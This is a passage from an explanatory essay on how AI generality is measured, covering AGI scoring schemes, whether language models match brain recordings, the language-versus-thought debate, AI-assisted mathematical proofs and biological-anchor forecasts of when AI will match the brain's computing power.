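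Researchers also disagree about what help a machine should have during a test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers use web searches to make up for unreliable recall, and very long inputs to make up for the lack of long-term memory. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Krakauer takes almost the opposite view, comparing a test without tools to a test of a literate person who is not allowed to write. The right amount of help depends on the purpose of the test. A firm that wants help with a month-long project can accept a system that keeps good notes, but a scientist studying how neural networks learn needs to know what the network does without notes.

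The total can mislead even if every domain score is sound. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% without being able to store any memories, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead changes the calculation so that high scores compensate less for low ones. It averages the results of a range of formulas, from the ordinary average to much stricter ones. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

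These lower figures depend on an arbitrary choice. One formula, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so the paper replaces zeros with one-millionth. With one-thousandth instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been twice as high. The paper also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. But the two percentages measure different things, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

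### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks written for machines have problems with construct validity too. The ADeLe team defined 18 abilities, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences, and wrote scales for rating how much of each a question requires. They compared the abilities 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those the questions tested. The overlap was never more than 40%, and for nine benchmarks it was zero. These figures depend on the team's own scales, but they are a good reason not to infer an ability from a benchmark's name.

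The team also used the scales to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. For each of 15 models, they compared a profile of the 18 abilities with the demands of new questions. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gives the first a higher chance of a correct answer 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, even for new types of task. The team first published the method in March 2025, so it needs testing on the much more capable models of 2026.

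The team says that the initial choice of abilities matters little, provided that researchers check how well the abilities predict results and keep the useful ones. Different lists might therefore work about equally well, so the predictions do not show that a model's mind is made up of these 18 abilities.

### Measuring breadth without assuming intelligence

Dhar and colleagues want to drop the idea of a hidden quality and measure only generality, a model's expected score across an environment of tasks. They also reject "stability", the assumption that a fixed set of tasks will remain representative. In their thought experiment about robot athletes, an engineer who prepares only for handball and badminton produces a robot that fails at polo.

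Their approach shows that one can predict a model's performance on untested tasks without knowing why its scores correlate. Suppose a law firm tries a model on 100 tasks chosen at random from its work, and the model succeeds at 90. The firm can expect it to succeed at about 90% of the remaining tasks, even if they have nothing in common. Pollsters similarly predict elections from random samples without assuming that one hidden quality determines how everyone votes. According to a theorem by Dhar and colleagues, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so testing four times as many tasks halves the margin.

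The prediction holds only for tasks from the same environment. If the firm starts to handle patents, it may learn little about the new work from its old sample.

Dhar and colleagues also point out that two models with the same average may differ in an important way, because one may fail only at the hardest tasks while the other fails at trivial ones. They therefore propose a second measure, based on how success falls as tasks become more difficult:

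Γ = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is the difficulty of a task, ψ(h) is the model's success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at. Γ is high when the successes are concentrated in a narrow range of difficulty.

Used alone, Γ gives absurd results. Suppose one model succeeds at every task up to difficulty 1 and fails at everything harder, while another does the same with a cutoff of 10. The second can do everything the first can and much more, but the first has a Γ about 32 times as high. Γ also requires a single scale of difficulty for all tasks, although tasks that are hard for people may be easy for machines. The expected score is more useful. A firm that worries about careless mistakes can report results on easy tasks separately.

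### An experiment to separate the two readings

Predictions about a new field require a theory of why abilities go together, although random sampling works without one. To decide between the deep and contingent readings, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they did not encounter in training and checking whether the results correlate with general capability. However, outsiders do not know what the models encountered, and a correlation might also arise because richer developers had trained their models on a wider range of material.

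A company that trains models could avoid both problems with an experiment. It would give several copies of one model the same amount of extra training, each in a different field, such as contract law, organic chemistry or nursing. Another copy would practise answering very easy questions in the same format, to show how much of any improvement came from getting used to the tests. The company would then test every copy in every field, and on tasks its staff invented after the training.

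The copy trained in law will improve at law whichever reading is right. It will also improve at chemistry and nursing if the deep reading is right, but hardly at all if the contingent reading is right. Suppose it gains 20 points in law, and gains 12 more points in chemistry and 10 more in nursing than the copy that practised easy questions. That would be strong evidence that developers do not have to train models separately for each improvement.

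If training a model in one field also raised its scores in others, that would not yet be evidence of a single ability. As with people, the tasks might draw on many small, overlapping skills, and training in law might strengthen some that chemistry also needs. The pattern of gains could help distinguish these explanations. If one ability were responsible, the untrained fields should improve in roughly the same proportions whichever field the developer chose for training, except where scores are near 0% or 100%. If training in law helped mainly with history, while training in chemistry helped mainly with nursing, neither a single ability nor the idea that developers have to train every ability separately could explain the gains.

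## What brain research says about language models

Whether or not the brain is a computer, it might have something in common with language models. Some neuroscientists think so because they can predict people's recorded brain activity from the activity inside a model. Other writers argue that language models cannot think, because brain research suggests that people do much of their thinking outside the parts of the brain that process language.

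### Predicting brain recordings from a model

Researchers compare a model with a brain by giving both the same text. Volunteers read or listen to it while a scanner or implanted electrodes record activity at many points in their brains. The researchers then run the text through the model and save its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each word. GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these studies use, has 48 layers, and each layer produces 1,600 numbers per word.

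Next, the researchers look for a weighted sum of these numbers that comes as close as possible to the activity at one point in the brain. With 1,600 weights to adjust and only a few hundred sentences, they could fit almost any recording. They therefore set some of the text aside, find the weights using the rest, and check how well those weights predict the brain's response to the text they set aside. One common score is:

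R² = 1 − (the model's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average response every time.

In the best-known study of this kind, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results. GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best, and in one dataset it explained 100% of the variation that any model could have explained, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Even untrained models, whose weights were random, did surprisingly well.

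Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, too, understands language partly by predicting what comes next, and that the design of these networks might make them more brainlike. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argued more cautiously that models and the brain's language regions correspond to some extent, but not one-to-one.

### Sentences from the same passage

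The results depend heavily on which text the researchers set aside for testing. In one of the three datasets, ten people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner. Schrimpf and colleagues picked the test sentences at random, so they had often used other sentences from the same passage to find the weights. Brain activity changes slowly, for reasons only partly related to the text, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other. A model can therefore do well just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar, even if it captures nothing else about them.

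In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a simple model to predict brain activity. It contained information only about which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were, and none about the words. With randomly chosen test sentences, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL could predict in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the other.

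A better test sets aside whole passages. The simple model then predicts nothing, as expected, while GPT2-XL's scores fall but stay above zero. When the same team, Hadidi and colleagues, tested models this way, the link between predicting words and predicting brain activity largely disappeared. Models that use context still did better than those that represent each word in isolation, but among the models that use context, those better at predicting the next word were not reliably better at predicting brain activity.

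### Length, position and word meanings

Even in a fair test, a model may predict brain activity for uninteresting reasons. Feghhi and colleagues explain how this happens in an untrained GPT2-XL. Researchers add up the network's activity over all the words in a sentence, and each word contributes a positive amount on average, so longer sentences produce larger totals. The network also encodes each word's position in the text. Its activity therefore reflects a sentence's length and position in the passage. Length and position alone predicted the scans better than the untrained network did, so we need not assume that its design resembles the brain's to explain its predictions.

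A trained model has learned much more than this. Feghhi and colleagues started with the simplest features and added others to find out how much of the model's success depends on that learning. The table shows their results for the passage-reading dataset, averaged over its two experiments.

| Information used to predict the scans | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 2.2% |
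| Length, position and fixed word meanings | 3.2% |
| Length, position, fixed word meanings, word senses and grammar | 3.5% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.4% |
| All of these together | 3.8% |

"Fixed word meanings" are lists of numbers that represent a word the same way wherever it appears, so "mouse" has the same numbers whether it means the animal or the computer device. All the percentages are low, partly because scans are noisy. Interpreting words in context seems to account for only a small part of GPT2-XL's success, since length, position and fixed word meanings predict almost as much.

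The match may still have something to do with understanding language. In another of the datasets, which used electrodes, activity in many places rises with each word as readers work out what a sentence means. A word's position may therefore predict brain activity because it indicates how much of the meaning the reader has put together. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot separate these possibilities with their data. They also acknowledge that small, noisy datasets may put large models at a disadvantage.

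The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, whose review of an earlier version appears in *Open reviews* (2025), called Hadidi and colleagues "unequivocally correct" about certain mistakes in earlier work but warned against condemning the whole field. He pointed out that most researchers set aside continuous stretches of text for testing. One such study, which used scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95, found that models better at predicting words were also better at predicting brain activity. Another found the same in a few people who had each listened to five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues agree that their paper is not a "blanket critique". Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one had chosen test items at random. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

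The 2021 study is therefore no longer good evidence that the brain understands language by predicting words. The larger studies are better evidence that some match exists, but they do not establish its cause.

### What a match can show

A language model whose activity predicts brain recordings may not work like a brain, because different processes can produce similar results, just as different algorithms can sort the same list. If a model worked like a brain, its activity should predict the recordings, but some people reverse this and conclude from successful prediction that a model works like a brain. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin criticised this kind of backwards reasoning in *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks* (2023).

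A match between a language model and brain recordings can be evidence of a shared mechanism, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the match. If sentence length and a list of word meanings predict the recordings nearly as well as the model does, the match gives little reason to think that the model and the brain process sentences alike.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) studied people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Models predicted brain activity in all three languages, so the match is not specific to English. Some layers of a model predicted brain activity better than others, but neither how unexpected each word was nor how much the layer compressed its information explained the pattern. This counts against the idea that brains and models match because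 both predict words. The paper raises the possibility that the match mainly reflects word meanings instead.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the match is specific to human language. This finding is compatible with the same alternative, because a model has to be trained on human language to learn what the words in it mean.

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) set a much higher standard. To pass, a model had to predict brain recordings better than several controls, such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. It also had to reproduce the patterns found when comparing one brain with another, and to predict recordings almost as accurately as repeated brain recordings predict each other. Finally, removing a particular kind of information from the model had to impair only the corresponding predictions.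 None of the 146 final comparisons met any of these four requirements.

Jia checked the method by treating one brain as if it were a model of another. Repeated recordings in one dataset passed the test of matching patterns, but comparisons between different people in another dataset did not. If one human brain can fail to match another on this test, a model's failure in the same dataset is weak evidence that it differs from brains in general. Jia does not claim that language models can never resemble brains.

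Researchers can test directly for a shared mechanism by changing something and seeing whether models and people respond in the same way. An earlier study found that AI models write longer chains of reasoning for problems that take people longer to solve, and took this as a sign that models and people reason alike. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made one of these models write more or less reasoning. This hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which take people longer. It may have learned to write at length about problems that look hard, whether or not it needs to.

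*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes an experiment in which researchers trained some models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting text. Across a set of more than 200 language tasks, these models did substantially worse than similar models without this training. Whatever allows a model to predict brain activity therefore seems to be useful for language, but it need not be a brainlike mechanism. A model that had lost some information about word meanings would probably do worse at both predicting brain activity and language tasks.

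A strong match with the brain would not show that a model is close to human intelligence. GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best in 2021, yet it can do very little of the work people use current models for. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that GPT2-XL was worst at predicting brain responses to passages involving emotions, social situations and physical common sense. Further training on these subjects improved its predictions. Such comparisons may help researchers find gaps in a model's knowledge, but researchers could find the same gaps with ordinary tests of social and physical reasoning.

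### Thinking without language

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, *Nature*, 2024) argues that people use language to communicate their thoughts rather than to think. It relies on a double dissociation, meaning that people can lose language and still think, or have trouble thinking and still use language.

Some of the evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. The New York Times (2024) reports that they can still do algebra and play chess. If they see 123 paired with 321, they can work out that 456 goes with 654.

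Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. A set of regions known as the language network becomes active when people read or hear sentences, but not when the same people work with numbers or think about what somebody else believes. If we needed language for these tasks, we would expect the network to be active during them too.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, reply that separate brain regions do not prove that thought is independent of language. They cite evidence that people with aphasia do worse on some reasoning tests that don't use words, and that some of them struggle to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. But strokes often damage neighbouring parts of the brain as well, so the loss of language may not be the cause.

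Their evidence about children is harder to explain in this way. Deaf children who have not learned a sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe, but adults with aphasia have no pronounced difficulty understanding other people's beliefs. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language helps people learn to understand others' beliefs, and that they can then do so without language.

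The two positions are therefore more compatible than they appear. Fedorenko and colleagues' evidence is mostly about what adults who have already learned language can do without it. Whether they could have developed the same abilities without language is a separate question, and one more relevant to AI, because language models acquire their abilities largely from text.

Lupyan and colleagues think a learner can get a great deal from text because words contain discoveries other people have made. Almost everyone can learn a system of number words, for example, though very few people could invent one. A network that learns to use such words may pick up some of the ideas behind them. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models show that strong powers of inference can come from language alone. It adds that human thought need not arise this way, since people clearly learn about objects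 and causes without words.

### Riley's argument against the AI industry

In November 2025, Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, used this research against the AI industry in an essay for The Verge. The essay's central claim, quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, is that human thinking is "largely independent of human language". Riley concludes that we have little reason to expect ever better models of language to equal or surpass human intelligence. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Large language mistake*, he holds that chatbots, for all their supposed complexity, "really are models of language".

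Others have attributed a stronger conclusion to the argument. Futurism reported it as showing that language models are "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent", and *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, also interprets it as ruling out thinking in such systems. The sentence that Slashdot quotes makes the weaker claim that progress in modelling language gives us little reason to expect intelligence, which means that intelligence could still appear.

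The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* reports that a Michigan judge cited the essay when penalising someone for a court filing, prepared with ChatGPT, that misstated the facts of real cases. The errors were a good reason for the penalty whether or not the neuroscience applies to ChatGPT.

Even the modest version assumes that a language model does only what the brain's language network does. But a language model is named for what it predicts, and it may have to learn more than language to predict it well. A network that has to complete "17 × 24 =" and thousands of similar problems will do best if it learns to multiply. People multiply using brain regions outside the language network, but a single artificial network can learn both multiplication and grammar.

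The division of labour between language and reasoning in human brains is a fact about how human brains develop, and it doesn't show that a language model can't reason. Developers train many current models on images as well as text, and reward them for solving problems in mathematics and programming. We have to examine such a model to find out whether it can reason.

Language may play a larger part in a model's reasoning than in ours. Lupyan and colleagues note that models do better at many tasks, though not all, when they write out their reasoning before answering. Even if people with aphasia can solve problems without words, words may still help a machine that solves problems differently.

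Fedorenko and colleagues' work does support a narrower warning, that if language and reasoning can occur separately in people, fluent language is poor evidence of reasoning. This is one more reason to heed Bender's warning against inferring a mind from a chatbot's text. But a fluent system may also be able to reason, and other evidence can show that it does.

### Looking for a language network inside models

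Researchers have also looked for a separate language network in the models. Neuroscientists find the language network in a person's brain by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same method to find units, or artificial neurons, that respond more strongly to sentences. They then switched those units off, which neuroscientists cannot do as precisely in people. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that this made the models significantly worse at language tasks.

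That paper extends the search to units involved in mathematics and in understanding what other people think. It covers 16 models, five of which process images as well as text. The researchers switched off the units they had identified and compared the effect with switching off random units or the least active ones. They needed this comparison because a network may get worse at a task whichever units it loses.

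Other work suggests that specialisation can develop during training. According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), models use the same units for different kinds of grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the broader claim that models develop a modular organisation. AlKhamissi and others have also designed models with brainlike specialised parts from the start.

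Riley's inference is doubtful whether or not these findings are correct. If a language model uses separate units for language and mathematics, it contains more than a language network, despite its name. If it uses the same units for both, its organisation differs from the brain's, so we cannot use the brain's organisation to infer what the model cannot do.

Researchers could also test how far the resemblance goes by switching off a model's language units and giving it problems written entirely in mathematical notation. If it still solved them, it would resemble the people with aphasia who can do algebra. If it solved them only with those units on, the intact model could still do mathematics, but it would be using the same machinery for mathematics and language.

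### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a fair test of Riley's argument because algebra and arithmetic are among the clearest examples of human thought that does not depend on the language network. If learning to model language did not lead to this kind of thought, language models should be bad at mathematics, but they have contributed to some of the most important recent results in the field.

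On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and these points are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

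According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge pointed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Alpöge said that Claude often "outpaced" him. His contribution was important, so the proof is not an example of a model working alone, but it would be hard to explain Claude's part in it as fluent writing without any reasoning.

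Two weeks later, on 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by one of its internal models. The conjecture states that any four-dimensional space that can be stretched and bent into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, without tearing or gluing, can also be turned into one smoothly, without kinks. The model constructed spaces for which this is impossible. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes six papers totalling about 465 pages and a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The Lean proof takes a different route from the paper that presents the main construction.

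The results are also hard to dismiss as repetition of the training data. There was no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, although the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a draft of a separate proof, written without AI. *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), on the Russian site 72news.ru, reports that the mathematician Ciprian Manolescu found new ideas in the disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which also builds on his work.

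Riley could reply, as LeCun might, that these systems are no longer pure language models. But the argument would then have little bearing on the prospects of the AI industry, which is building and selling such systems.

The mathematical results do not show that models can do everything people can. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and identify exactly where the model went wrong. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Brain scans cannot settle the question, so models have to be tested on such tasks directly.

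## Forecasts based on the brain's computing power

Forecasters have also predicted when machines will match the brain by estimating how much computing power it would take to do what the brain does, then extending the trend in computing power until it reaches that amount.

### Counting edges and synapses

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its job fairly well. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treated it as a million detectors, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take:

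1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina, a computer would need about 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match it. The best supercomputers of 1998 reached a few per cent of that speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s.

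Moravec had made a bolder forecast ten years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about advanced AI, recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Moravec estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹³ operations per second in his 1988 book and predicted human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Supercomputers were fast enough by 2010, but nobody knew how to program one to do what a person can.

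The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumed 10¹⁴ synapses, each doing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match this in 2023.

### Enough computation to do the same tasks

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a much more careful estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The main calculation multiplies three uncertain numbers:

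| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP to model the effect of each signal | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP per second for the whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

A single FLOP is enough if a signal only raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell by a fixed amount. The higher figure allows for complications, such as changes in a signal's effect over several milliseconds. Carlsmith thought that computing when each neuron fires, and learning, might fit within the same range. The signalling rate is far below Kurzweil's 200 because firing uses a lot of energy, and the brain does not have enough for all its neurons to fire that often.

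Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%. This is an estimate of what would be enough, and a more efficient design might need less. It assumes that a computer could do the brain's tasks, but not that the brain performs FLOPs or is built like a computer. The estimate could therefore be sound even if Brette is right that the brain has no program.

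By 2020 a computer chip costing about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so Moravec's forecast of affordable hardware was roughly right. Kurzweil's forecast was much too optimistic, because at that price $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP per second. He expected it to buy 2,000 times as much by 2023, and prices did not fall nearly fast enough to close the gap.

The fastest supercomputer of 2020 did about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith warned that this did not mean human-level AI was close, because somebody still had to create the software. AI developers now do this by training a neural network, which takes far more computing than using it. One image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, and training it took about a billion times as much.

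### A childhood's worth of computing

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, therefore estimated the computing needed for training. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) introduced a model for forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used several biological yardsticks, or "anchors". One was the computing a human brain does as a person grows up. For others, Cotra assumed a network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much training it would need, depending on whether it had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. The largest anchor was all the computing done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes.

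Cotra weighted each yardstick and, as Epoch AI explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The model then predicted when a developer could afford the required training, given trends in spending, computer prices and algorithmic efficiency. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

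The childhood yardstick is the easiest to check. With Carlsmith's central figure and 10⁹ seconds of growing up, which is about 32 years, it comes to:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

| Model | Released | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | roughly 10²³ FLOP |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

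The figure for PaLM, a Google language model, follows from its published size and amount of training data. It had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion pieces of text, using about six operations per parameter for each piece. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by outsiders.

Developers had therefore passed the yardstick of a childhood's worth of computing by 2022. PaLM could explain jokes, but it solved only a little over half of a standard set of school word problems. GPT-4, trained with about 20 times the yardstick, and GPT-5, with about 50 times, both fell well short of an educated adult on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. Matching the yardstick was evidently not enough to produce an adult's abilities with the methods of the time. One likely reason is that evolution has already shaped the brain a child learns with.

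A defender of the yardstick could answer that the brain may do more than 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith's full range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, puts the brain's total over a childhood between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was already above the bottom of that range, and GPT-5's was still below the top. A range this wide makes the yardstick hard to refute, but also too vague to predict a particular year.

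### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks that no biological quantity can be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That would be an obvious mistake because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

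Yudkowsky adds that the computing power needed for AGI depends on what engineers know. Cotra allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky applies that rate to the past, where it seems to imply that researchers in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with their own methods and only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of the following decade. In 2006, however, researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. Assuming a steady rate of improvement may obscure discoveries without which no affordable amount of computing power would be enough.

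The essay also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's date fit the rule well. That is a reason to examine the forecast's assumptions more closely, but it does not identify an error in them. Yudkowsky himself, as a teenager in 1999, gave 2020 as the most realistic date for self-improving AI to surpass humanity.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who explained Cotra's report on the blog Cold Takes, replied that the report was useful for setting bounds on the date of AGI, not for pinpointing it. Once developers can afford to train AGI by brute force, someone probably will, unless someone has already found a cheaper way. The discoveries Yudkowsky expected would bring AGI sooner, so they don't undermine an estimate of the latest likely date. Karnofsky also said that a forecast based on watts would be worth considering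 if AI had improved as steadily with electrical power as it had with computation.

This is a good answer to the comparison with watts, because more computation has made models better. But the bound holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Models with the same basic design have since improved far more than that, although developers have also added new training methods.

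Karnofsky's defence also fits the claim "probably by the 2050s" better than "around 2052". Cotra treated the model's output as a rough central estimate, reasoning that unforeseen delays might cancel out unforeseen shortcuts, though they also might not.

### How much computing one neuron does

A neuroscientist might object that the brain's computing power has no definite value, because it depends on how much of the biology one counts. Carlsmith collected estimates ranging from about 10¹² operations per second, counting only signals at synapses, to 10⁴³ FLOP per second for a simulation that follows single molecules.

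A 2021 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues shows how wide the choice can be even for one cell. They fed random signals to a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from the cortex and trained an artificial network to predict the neuron's voltage and firing each millisecond. A network of seven layers, each with 128 channels, reached high accuracy. When comparing a moment when the simulated cell fired with one when it did not, the network rated firing as more likely at the correct moment 99% of the time.

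*Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) describes an earlier, simpler model of this general type of neuron, which Poirazi and Mel built in 2003 with two layers. But studies of that period predicted only how often a neuron fires on average, not exactly when. Later models were more complex because researchers wanted them to imitate the neuron more exactly. The difficulty also depends on the species. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that human neurons are harder to imitate than the corresponding ones in rats.

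Carlsmith estimates that running such a network requires between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each cell. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons needed one, the total would be between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP per second, a thousand to a million times Carlsmith's central figure. The childhood yardstick would rise to between 10²⁷ and 10³⁰ FLOP.

However, a machine only has to match the brain's performance, not reproduce its cells. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that evolution tends to produce intricate designs even where simple ones would do, and that engineers can often make up for a crude design with extra power, as the builders of early aeroplanes did. Language models already write programs and decipher letters without simulating neurons. The complexity of neurons is therefore poor evidence that machines need 10²¹ FLOP per second.

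But the same reply weakens the case for 10¹⁵. If a machine doesn't have to work like a brain, it may need far less computing than a brain-based estimate suggests, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. The estimate is then at most a ceiling, and even that relies on the assumption that a simple model of synapses includes everything thinking depends on, which the neuroscientist doubts. Physics offers a more secure ceiling. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can perform no more than about 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument persuasive but not conclusive. This ceiling is also more than ten million times the central estimate, so the true figure could still be far higher than that estimate.

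### Why the dates moved

In 2022, two years after the report, Cotra brought the median forward to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions behind these forecasts with measurements collected by Epoch AI. Scott Alexander discusses the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026.

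In both models, effective computing is the amount of computing developers use multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Their big mistake was underestimating progress in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times.

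Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a successful network from 2012, halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, since researchers could not practise on it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had acknowledged that this estimate had received less work than any other part of the model.

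The forecast date depends far more on the growth rate than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Alexander describes the model as requiring growth by a factor of about 10¹², which takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by one or two years. Even the highest figure suggested by the single-neuron networks, a million times Carlsmith's central estimate, would add only about 6 years at the faster rate or 11 at the slower. The objection that the brain's computation has no definite value is a good one, but taking it into account would not have corrected Cotra's date.

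When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander concludes that the method was largely sound and that one bad number spoiled the forecast. This is somewhat generous, since nobody can yet check the new date and his evidence for it is that it matches what people in the field now expect. The original report was also overconfident, giving AGI by about 2030 a chance of no more than 10%. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had attributed this partly to the model's use of single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges.

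Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI well before 2050, but says he did so partly for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a fundamentally new approach, but instead they got more out of the existing one than Cotra expected.

### Where the analogy does the work

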